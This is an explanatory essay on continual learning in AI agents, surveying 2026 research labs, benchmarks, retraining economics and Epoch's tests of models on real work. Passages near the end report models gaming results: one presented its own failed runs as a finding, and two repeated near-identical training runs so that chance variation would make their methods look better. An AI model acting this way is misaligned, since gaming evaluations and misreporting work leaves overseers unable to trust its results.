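Sutton and Khurram Javed hope to build a complete system from such ideas. In 2026 they left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs fundamentally new ideas.

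Oak Lab is a research programme that has not yet produced results. Its founders describe methods they hope to combine over the next couple of years.

The central idea is to give every weight its own step size and have the system learn what each should be. Sutton says that this, together with a steady supply of new units, would make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Separate step sizes could reduce the forgetting in the two-weight network from the previous section, where training on task B moved the weights from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and halved the output on task A. If the step size for w₁ were a hundredth of the one for w₂, training would end near (0.99, −0.99). The output on B would still be correct, and the output on A would fall only from 1 to 0.99.

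In this example, we know which weight to protect, but Oak Lab's system would have to work that out for each of its weights from a single stream of experience, without being told where one task ends and the next begins. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines the larger design, in which every component learns continually and the system keeps forming new abstractions to plan with. For example, an abstraction might treat a flight between two cities as one step rather than as millions of muscle movements.

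Javed doesn't think these methods would work if simply switched on in an existing language model. A network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else, so Oak Lab would train new models from scratch. He expects the new approach to perform worse than the current one at first, and thinks this is why large companies with products to sell won't pursue it. That is plausible, but if he is right, we could learn little from poor early results about whether the approach works.

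The founders want a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a dim light bulb. Javed says this is impossible with current technology but may be possible in five to ten years. Sutton supports this by reasoning that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a hundredfold improvement in ten years. To reach 20 watts by then, a 2,000-watt version would have to be possible today. Over five years, the same rate gives only a tenfold improvement.

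Javed also illustrates the flexibility he wants from continual learning with people who lose their internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. The brain can thus replace something it has relied on for 20 years. The example supports his point about flexibility, but the learning it describes is slow.

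Other new companies are pursuing similar goals. Fortune (2026) lists Adaption Labs, Core Automation and Ineffable Intelligence, whose founders came from leading AI companies.

### Whether these designs learn new skills

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough. He said the idea was already around and the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still have to give the model neatly packaged data and decide which parts of the model to update and when. When several learning systems run at once, it can also be hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

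Liu would expect a human-level learner to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb what it learns without overwriting old memories. The tests of HOPE cover only the last of these. The researchers chose the languages, supplied the study material, and didn't ask the model to notice that it lacked a skill. According to Transformer, Google also didn't test whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real-world settings. The roboticist Chris Paxton thought HOPE still seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks", given how much smaller it is than leading models. Ali Behrouz, who led the work, said he doubted that it was enough for continual learning.

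Liu writes on his UIC page, *Lifelong and Continual Learning*, that catastrophic forgetting is "nearly resolved" with the help of large pretrained models, and that there is always room for better transfer of knowledge between tasks. If he is right, a design that mainly reduces forgetting addresses the easier part of the problem. Charlie O'Neill, however, reports that models deteriorate after a few hundred small updates. Both could be right if pretrained models handle a modest number of distinct tasks well but not endless minor corrections.

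Work from 2026 answers some of this criticism. NC State's *Researchers Improve AI’s Ability to Learn New Tasks Without Sacrificing Performance* (2026) announced CHEEM, a framework that lets an already trained model learn new tasks while performing as well as before on old ones. CHEEM also uses fewer computational steps for simpler tasks. But Liu also wants a system that finds its own problems and data, which is different from learning a new task well.

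The better answer so far comes from Cursor's programming models, which have a conventional design. They improved slightly through frequent updates based on customers' work, and Javed accepts them as examples of continual learning. But he considers the method very inefficient because the model learns from thousands of users at once. He says a programmer who wants to teach it something specific shouldn't have to compete with 100,000 other people over what it learns.

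## Whether AI agents get better with experience

Cursor's programming models improve when thousands of users correct them. A firm that gives an AI agent a job is more narrowly concerned with whether the agent will do its fiftieth assignment better than its first because of what it learned in between. Since June 2026, several research groups have released tests of this, mostly for agents that learn through their context window or saved notes.

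### Telling learning apart from ability

Most tests reset the model before each problem, so it can't use what it learned from earlier ones. Letting it keep its memory isn't enough to measure learning. Suppose two agents each answer 40 questions about a database. One scores 0.7 throughout, and the other rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The first has the higher total, but only the second shows any sign of learning, and its scores may have risen just because the later questions were easier.

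Researchers at Snorkel AI and two universities dealt with this problem in Continual Learning Bench, which they released in June 2026. They run every system twice on the same questions. In one run, the system can carry over whatever it likes from question to question. In the other, they reset it after each question. The difference is the *gain*:

gain = score with experience − score without experience

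The difficulty of the questions and the ability of the model affect both scores, so what remains is mostly the effect of experience. But a system that already does well has less room to improve. *Normalized gain* therefore divides the gain by the room available:

normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If the maximum score is 1.0, an agent that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it has a normalized gain of 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. Education researchers have used the same measure to compare physics courses.

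A weak system can still get a high gain because it starts so badly. In a talk that Snorkel AI posted in August, Parth Asawa, who leads the project, therefore recommended looking at gain, score and cost together. He also explained why nobody can build such a test by stringing existing ones together. Solving one problem from a mathematics competition barely helps with the next, so if an agent didn't improve, we couldn't tell whether it had failed to learn or there was nothing to learn. The problems need to share something that an agent can discover.

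### A database that changes halfway

Continual Learning Bench covers six kinds of work: programming, monitoring radio signals, predicting patients' survival, searching a database, playing poker and forecasting sales. In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews. The researchers disguised the column names and stored electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. For each question, the agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries. A right answer scores the share of those queries the agent didn't use, and a wrong answer scores zero.

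In one question, the agent must count the verified electronics purchases. An agent that has already found the right table and knows that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases needs one query and scores 0.93, while an agent without that experience might need three and score 0.80.

After question 20, the researchers add a column of new electronics prices to the database but leave the old one in place, so a query that used to return the right price still runs but now returns an outdated one. They tell the agent that the database has changed, and the agent finds out when its answers are wrong, but it has to work out which parts of its knowledge are still correct.

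Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on this task when it ran in Claude Code. It averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without, a normalized gain of 43.6%. The gains were smaller when averaged over all six tasks.

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
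| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Retrieval of stored memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Everything in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Playbook of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

The simplest method, leaving the whole history in the context window, beat most of the systems built specifically to manage memory. The exception was Mem0, which did as well with GPT-5.4 at the same cost. The margins of error are several percentage points, so the ranking of the top systems is uncertain. The figures on Snorkel AI's leaderboard had shifted slightly by late November. Sonnet 4.6 gained 24.1% both with plain context and in Claude Code. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had moved ahead of plain context, with a gain of 22.4% compared with 18.9%.

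The leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems. The newest model among them, Claude Opus 4.7, came out in April, months before the models that learned ARC Prize's games so efficiently. The results therefore describe agents of early 2026.

### Old beliefs and new mistakes

Gains varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a normalized gain of about 75% in sales forecasting. In the survival task, no system learned much, although experts had judged that there was something to learn. One likely reason is that the sales task reports a score after every forecast, while the survival task reports none. In the survival task, the agent can only check whether its conclusions from different studies are consistent. This illustrates premise 2 of the keystone argument, that the system can get the data and feedback it needs.

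The researchers often saw agents form a wrong belief early and keep it even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Asawa suspects that notes can make this worse, because a model may rely on what it has written down and be less likely to revise it, but this is only his intuition.

Some agents made the opposite mistake by giving too much weight to the latest result. One decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast about 228 sales a year for the next five years. After its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it forecast 321 sales in the first year, rising to 580 in the fifth. A human analyst would probably have chosen a forecast between the two.

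Experience can even make an agent perform worse. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) over 120 hands when the researchers reset it after every hand, but only 115 with a notepad. The opponent changed its style of play four times, so notes about one style may have misled the agent about the next.

An agent can also have the right information and not use it. In the survival task, one agent had seen family history, education and cognitive test results in earlier studies. The fifteenth study lacked those variables, but the agent had to estimate survival for 28 groups of patients defined by them. It concluded that the definitions came from "a different study schema" and gave all 28 groups the same estimate, which scored almost nothing.

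Premise 4 is that a system keeps a skill and can build further skills on it. The researchers measured how well systems carried old lessons into new conditions by looking separately at the first question after each change, when an agent has only its older experience to draw on. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad benefited most from old experience on these questions, but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with plain context got almost no benefit on them, and nearly all its gain came from practice under the current conditions. A firm whose work rarely changes might therefore prefer a different memory system than a firm whose work changes every month.

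### Ten attempts at an unfamiliar board game

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research group Epoch AI, tests newer models by having agents play an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. The game has 21 scored objectives, which players must discover for themselves, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. An agent plays ten times and can take notes. Its score is the better of its last two playthroughs.

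To measure learning, Epoch also runs the agent with only two playthroughs, both of which count, and subtracts that score from the score with ten. At the end of July 2026, the differences were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the experiment, and other leading models achieved two or three more. An improvement of that size in about three months suggests the June results from Continual Learning Bench may already understate what agents can learn from notes.

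Epoch also had people play under similar conditions, for up to 60 paid hours each. Since GPT-6 Astra came out in September, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best. Astra's first scores depended heavily on one card that let it avoid most of the game's problems with fatigue and travel. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch banned the card because it wanted to measure whether players learn the game as a whole.

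In September, Epoch stopped giving agents 18 playthroughs because the eight beyond the first ten didn't help much. An outside audit in July had found a possible cause in the agents' notes, which contained contradictions and filled up with anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wants to know whether agents will do this without prompting, but a harness that required it might produce larger gains.

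### Five assignments that build on each other

In most jobs, unlike in playing one game ten times, each assignment draws on earlier ones but requires something new. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, contains 120 tasks with this structure, written by more than 50 professionals. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to attempt the next.

One task concerns a team whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists the later bug fixes that affect the chip. It then measures how far a faulty counter is off, adapts the fixes to the old design, tests the security of the result, and writes a notice for buyers of the faulty chips. At each later level, it needs findings or files from earlier ones.

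The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five levels in 28 tasks (23.3%). In this version of the exam, an agent that fails a level learns which part of its work was wrong and can revise it once. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, this feedback and the chance to revise raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

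These numbers reflect skill as well as learning. An agent that already knows a lot about processors may pass the first level without having learned anything from the exam. With feedback, the median share of tasks in which agents got past each level fell from 62.5% at the first to 8.3% at the fifth. That drop could reflect a failure to build on experience, but the later levels are also harder. To pass a level, an agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist, and the average checklist grows from 19 items to 37. If an agent satisfied each item 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 56% of levels with 19 items and only 32% of those with 37.

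Of the tasks in which an agent passed the exam's first level, it passed the second in a median of 55%. Of those in which it passed the fourth, it passed the fifth in 80%. The increase doesn't show that agents learned as they went, because the tasks in which they got that far were probably the ones that suited them best. The 5.3-point rise is also ambiguous, since a second attempt would help even an agent that forgot everything afterwards.

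The exam's creators point out the missing comparison, which would require repeating the exam with the agent's notes reset before each task and everything else the same. The difference in results would show how much agents benefit from what they carry from one task to another. For now, the exam is weak evidence about how much agents learn from long, connected assignments, though it is good evidence that they struggle with them.

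### A head start that mostly disappears

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared five agents that kept their files and conversation from project to project with the same five agents starting each project afresh. The agents worked through series of three to five related machine-learning projects, such as forecasting traffic on several road networks, with 30 minutes for each project. They could submit many solutions, which the researchers scored on hidden data after the run.

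The researchers tracked the best solution so far on a scale from 0 to 100. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, the agents with experience led their inexperienced versions by an average of 24.0 points. The lead was 15.7 points at halfway, 6.5 at three quarters and 1.2 at the end, when only two of the five agents, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were still ahead.

Most of the early lead comes from submitting a working solution sooner, because an agent scores zero until it does. Kimi K3 took 9.5 minutes on average to do this with experience and 18.7 minutes without it. When Qin and colleagues started the clock at each agent's first working solution and subtracted the quality of that solution, none of the five agents kept an advantage from experience. There was therefore no general sign that experience made agents better at improving a solution once they had one.

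This partly supports premise 3, that the system learns fast enough to close a gap soon. An agent that reaches a usable solution in half the time is valuable to a firm with a tight deadline. But if it only reaches the same solution a few minutes earlier, it hasn't gained a new ability. The strongest agents may also have had little left to learn. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best among the agents without experience, and their final solutions were slightly worse with it, while Sonnet 4.6 started lower and gained 7.6 points. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once, so small differences mean little.

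There was some evidence that learning builds up. The researchers designed three artificial series of projects with a shared hidden structure. In these series, the average benefit of experience was larger on each later project than on the first for four of the five agents.

### Having experience and using it

Qin and colleagues then tested whether the content of the lessons mattered. They used a series of projects on forecasting energy data and started a fresh agent for each project. Some agents received cards summarising earlier experiments in the same series, including the evidence and when each lesson applied. Others received cards from an unrelated series or no cards.

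Relevant cards gave Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol better first solutions than unrelated cards did, but lower scores when the researchers averaged the score of each model's best solution so far over the whole half hour. Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final solution about as much as relevant ones, so part of the benefit probably did not come from the particular lessons. In one run, very specific cards led Sonnet to stay with a weaker type of forecasting model than it might have found on its own.

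Qin and colleagues conclude that retaining experience and using it are separate capabilities. A harness can do much of the retaining by saving files. To use those files well, an agent has to pick out the lesson that applies, check that it still holds and keep looking for something better. Premise 4 requires both capabilities, and using experience currently seems to be the harder one.

How much experience helps also depends on how closely the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of storing experience in programming, research and reasoning tasks. The memory systems differed little when tasks were simply placed in a row, but differed more clearly on carefully constructed sequences. Gains were often small in the plain sequences and on held-out tasks, and memory sometimes made the agents worse. Continual Learning Bench also uses carefully constructed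 sequences, so the gains it measures may be larger than those at a firm whose assignments have less in common.

How much an agent improves with experience also depends on the model. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains. Agents generally did better when they worked through the subtasks in order, but the improvement varied widely between models and domains. *SCLATE* (2026) similarly found large differences in how well models used the same harness and memory. A memory system that fails with one model may therefore work with the next.

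Checking that an agent hasn't lost earlier abilities may help its gains accumulate. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) examines programs that repeatedly revise an agent to improve its results. The gains from successive revisions added up only when the process included safeguards against such losses. Cursor's tests for regressions before each release serve the same purpose.

### Different changes need different updates

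Most of these tests compare ways of storing text. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, also includes methods that change a model's weights. It compares eight methods on the same model, which has eight billion weights, and distinguishes four ways in which the model's work might change:

- It has to learn a new subject.
- Particular facts change while others stay the same.
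- The data drift gradually, as companies' annual reports do.
- The model's own actions alter the situation it faces next.

No method did best at everything. Self-distillation worked well for new subjects. After the model was trained on software tools, finance and biology in turn, self-distillation was the only method that left it at least as good in each as it had been at the start. Rewriting the model's instructions caused the most severe forgetting.

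For changed facts, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They updated the model on facts that had changed and used facts that had stayed the same to check for damage. Self-distillation did poorly here because it keeps a model close to its previous behaviour, which protects old errors as well as old skills. The researchers call this failure to replace outdated knowledge "catastrophic memorizing". The agents that kept wrong beliefs about a database had a similar problem.

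Reinforcement learning adapted best to changed facts, which is surprising because it is usually a poor way to teach facts. However, it was sensitive to unreliable rewards. The result would be worth testing on larger models.

When the model's own actions changed its situation, both a growing list of lessons and ordinary fine-tuning helped. A fast learner that did many kinds of work would therefore probably need several ways to update itself. It would probably also have to recognise which kind of change it faces in order to choose the right method, a choice people currently make.

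### Longer work, vaguer goals and human learners

Continual Learning Bench, *Continual Learning Exam* and Continual AutoResearch all tested models with fixed weights, so their modest results are evidence about notes and context windows, not about methods that change the weights. Asawa expects another year or two of easy progress from notes but thinks lasting learning will eventually have to happen in the weights. He would train new models from scratch, starting with a stage that teaches them how to learn.

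The sequences are also short. The tasks in Continual Learning Bench have between 12 and 120 parts, and an agent in Continual AutoResearch has at most four earlier projects to learn from. Our programmer might make 500 corrections in ten weeks. Plain context may lose its advantage in sequences that long, because the full history would no longer fit in the context window. Longer tests are expensive, but *SCLATE* provides a platform for running agents through simulated days or weeks.

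Most of the tests supply clear goals and answers that a computer or another AI model can check. This leaves out much of what Patel wanted from his podcast assistant, which was to learn an audience's taste. Asawa says this kind of learning is very hard to test, partly because simulated users are poor substitutes for real ones. The researchers therefore mostly assume premise 2, since they have already given the agent something to learn from. The tests provide no evidence for premise 5, that copies pool what they learn, because each agent learns only from its own experience. Qin and colleagues suggest studying groups of agents next, but expect it will be harder to tell which agent's experience led to an improvement.

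Finally, few of these tests include human results. Nobody has published how much a new data engineer would improve over the same 40 questions, so it is hard to tell whether a normalized gain of 25% is low. Snorkel AI is now collecting human results for some of its tasks.

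## Gaps that closed while deployed models stayed fixed

Agents have so far improved only modestly from their own experience, but each new generation of models has been much better than the last. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. So even if a fast continual learner could close most gaps, developers may be able to close many of them without one by training and releasing better models.

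### Retraining compared with learning on the job

To close a gap by retraining, a developer first has to notice it, perhaps from complaints or a poor test score. The developer then builds or buys practice tasks with a way to score attempts, trains a new version on them, tests it and releases it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that it is easy to find suppliers of such tasks with revenue above $100 million or even $1 billion. He considers their average product remarkably poor, yet the leading companies clearly benefit from buying it. He also thinks the quality can be fixed, which suggests that retraining can close many more gaps.

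| | Retraining | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Usually weeks or months, until the next version | Possibly hours or days, if practice is quick |
| Cost | High, but all customers share it | Lower for each lesson, but each firm's copy has to learn separately unless copies pool what they learn |
| Breadth | Every customer gets the skill | One user or firm gets it, again unless copies pool |
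| Private knowledge | Only what customers release for training | Whatever the firm lets its own copy see |

If the practice tasks for a skill cost $1 million to build, and teaching the skill on the job to one firm's copy of a model costs $500, retraining is cheaper when more than 2,000 firms need the skill. Far more firms than that need to read balance sheets, so retraining is cheaper for that skill. Teaching on the job is cheaper for a skill that only one organization needs, such as reading a particular laboratory's slides.

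Epoch AI has seen both kinds of gap in its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on tasks that the research group does regularly. They dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But when they asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic in Epoch's style and gave it many examples, it crammed in too much information to communicate effectively. Developers have good reason to train models to make acceptable charts, because many customers want them, but hardly anyone outside Epoch needs its particular style.

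### Gains in software and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best success rate was 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The best rate rose about sixfold in nine months, although Fable 5 still failed most of the projects.

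Programming improved quickly too. On the hardest tasks in an earlier version of FrontierCode, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and Fable 5 scored 29.3%, according to Anthropic's figures in Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage* reports that Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 in less than three months and raised the score on Terminal-Bench-Science from 24.7% to 52.6%. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for its successor. The successor also took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75.

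These models went on sale with fixed weights, so the gains came from what developers did between versions. Some of the gains probably came from training on similar tests, but firms also use the models for real work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to company data in the newsletter post *moving faster than policy*. The share for September was over 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October.

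Retraining closes some gaps faster than others. At its release, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

### Mathematical results and the weights behind them

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of work in total.

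In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm is deterministic (it makes no random choices), and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

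The spanning-tree algorithm is the clearest example of a discovery made with fixed weights. The researchers used GPT-6.2 Astra, a commercial model whose weights don't change with use. Similarly, a startup's research system found a proof of a 2008 conjecture about the limits of quantum computers by the third day of a run. The system used an unreleased Anthropic model, according to Linford (2026), *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*. That model's weights were probably fixed too, since it belonged to another company.

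The Navier–Stokes proof is a less clear case because OpenAI ran its own model and could have trained it further between attempts. Eighty-eight hours is a short time for further training, but Cursor can retrain its programming model in five hours. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's AI-generated proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between elementary particles. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November.

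The origin of the method for Navier–Stokes is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is still correct but is weaker evidence that the model can find new methods by itself.

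### New results without new concepts

Language models have now produced at least one correct and original scientific idea, the spanning-tree algorithm. In late 2025, sceptics could still ask why models trained on millions of books had produced none. Steven Byrnes's argument is harder to refute, because it is about building up a body of new concepts, each resting on earlier ones, and a model can solve an old problem without doing that.

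Any computer science student can understand the spanning-tree problem. Researchers had known since 1995 how to solve it equally fast using random choices, so a solution without them might need only a clever combination of familiar ideas. Lambert expects many discoveries of this kind in biology and chemistry, because models are superhuman at searching the literature and connecting small fields whose researchers rarely meet.

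A long proof is better evidence against Byrnes. The written version of the Yang–Mills proof runs to 1,147 pages, and a proof of that length depends on many intermediate results. Most of the new ones can't have been in the training data, so if the weights were fixed, the system must have kept them in its context or notes and built on them for hundreds of pages. That would show that a fixed model can accumulate new knowledge. But an intermediate result can be new without containing a new concept, and outside mathematicians could not yet check for new concepts because OpenAI had not released the written proof by 12 November. If they found new definitions in it and began to use them on other problems, that would count strongly against Byrnes.

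In September, dozens of agents took 11 days to turn the known human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into one that a computer could check, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Fable 5.2 built such a proof in 30 hours. The set-ups may have differed, but the comparison suggests that within about two months AI became much better at carrying out a long, known plan. It provides little evidence about progress with new concepts.

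Famous proofs are also a selected sample, because few people hear about the failures. A twelve-week project archived the dull studies along with the good ones. In it, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) concludes that the agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code but had few new ideas. At the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected a claim of their own before publishing it. Most of the experiments used small language models, which may have left less room for important discoveries.

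### How models did on Epoch's own work

Epoch repeated its staff-task test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

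The score is the share of Epoch's requirements that a piece of work meets. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 65%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 reached 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new version closed about half of the remaining gap to 100%, while OpenAI's made no progress on it.

Work can score highly and still need to be redone. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report with that conclusion would need to be redone even if it met most of the other requirements.

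The results explain why models can prove famous theorems but still fall short at ordinary research work. A proof checker verifies whether each step is valid, so an agent can discard thousands of bad attempts. Agents have no equivalent check for whether a research question is dull or a chart is cluttered.

### Missing experience or weak judgement

Epoch's employees do these tasks regularly, so they have experience the models lacked. The cluttered graphic looks like a failure that experience could fix, though the model already had many examples of the style. It may have needed corrections to its own attempts, or it may be poor at inferring a style from examples.

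The misread experiment is harder to explain by a lack of local experience, because a competent researcher on their first day at Epoch would probably ask why a fifth of the runs had returned nothing. Outside contractors know the profession but not the firm, so local knowledge can't be the main reason a model falls short of a good contractor. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and local knowledge could well explain the remaining gap between them and Epoch's employees on that task.

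In another test, Epoch tried to separate missing knowledge from other weaknesses. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way to train a model. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make their methods look better.

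Newer models had apparently memorised the paper but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, not just having them. That seems right, but the models may also have lacked experience that goes beyond knowing the paper. Papers rarely teach when to persist, but someone who had watched the method fail and then work might have known to keep going.

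More experience can also make an agent's search worse. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that research agents tend to stay close to their early ideas, even with much more computing time. Its method starts several copies of an agent with the same saved files but an empty conversation, lets each run for a while, and continues from the best one. Across 13 long research and engineering tasks, this improved the average score by 66% over a single run and by 44.4% over choosing the best of several independent runs, for the same amount of computation. The agents seem to have done better because they kept their files but lost the record of how they had produced them.

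Learning on the job also depends on judgement. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better human work. Unless someone else supplied the feedback, an agent like that could practise for months and become more confident in its mistakes. Fast learning would therefore not automatically close the gap in judgement, and weak judgement would make other gaps slower to close.

Retraining may at least partly improve judgement. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention broader analyses contending that AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. The two findings are compatible if choosing the next experiment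 is easier to practise than choosing a question worth years of work.

But a developer can only create training tasks for a weakness it can identify. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and says its remaining unevenness no longer consists of simple errors, which makes it harder to describe. Retraining may therefore close gaps more slowly as the easily described ones run out.

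### Whether large effects need continual learning

Patel wrote in 2025 that if AI progress stopped, the systems of the time would not transform the economy. He thought large companies were holding back because it was hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of models that didn't improve with practice, not because their managers were stodgy. Mowshowitz replied that models stuck at roughly that level, without continual learning, would still be transformational, because people would build their work around what the models could do. Lambert went further and called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that distracts clever people. According to Transformer, he thought developers only had to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning.

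Patel's and Mowshowitz's claims have not been tested directly, because progress didn't stop. In software, though, Lambert and Mowshowitz seem right that large effects don't require models that learn on the job. Anthropic's engineers handed over most of their coding to models that lacked this ability. The Remote Labor Index results fit Patel's view better, since even a much better model failed most of the freelance projects, but they don't show whether it would have succeeded if it could learn on the job. Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that other weaknesses, such as being bad at acting independently or just being confused, were holding AI back on most useful tasks. Epoch's tests suggest that this is still partly true.

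The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different doubt about retraining, based on its cost. He calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same factor again as developers had by 2025 would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year and a million new data centres, for only a modest gain in performance. This is because each similar gain requires multiplying the computation. Suppose a score rises by five points whenever spending on practice grows tenfold. Increasing spending from $1 million to $100 million would then raise the score by ten points, but raising it by another ten would require spending $10 billion.

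If Ord is right, developers can't keep closing gaps just by adding more of the same practice. They can still improve the practice tasks or the training method, or give a model more computing time when it is used. The gains of 2026 show that these options, together with whatever scaling was affordable, were enough to keep closing gaps for at least another year.

Falling prices help too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than for any other transformative technology, and Epoch estimates the drop at about 13-fold a year. If training costs fell equally fast, a thousand times as much practice would cost no more in about 2.7 years than today's amount costs now. But Epoch's figure is for matching a level models have already reached, and going beyond it may not get cheaper at the same rate. Ord's calculation is also a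 reason to want a system that learns more from each example.

### Forecasts of when continual learning will arrive

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, his prediction looks wrong for the kind of learning Patel wanted. Leading models still don't keep one user's corrections in their weights, and agents that save notes learn only part of what they could from experience. Douglas could claim partial success if "satisfying" includes saved notes, since Epoch's board-game test showed little benefit from extra practice in July but a clear benefit by October.

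Dario Amodei said the problem is "not as difficult as it seems" but gave no deadline, so his claim is hard to check. Progress with notes and frequent retraining supports it a little, but repeated small updates damage a model, which is evidence against it.

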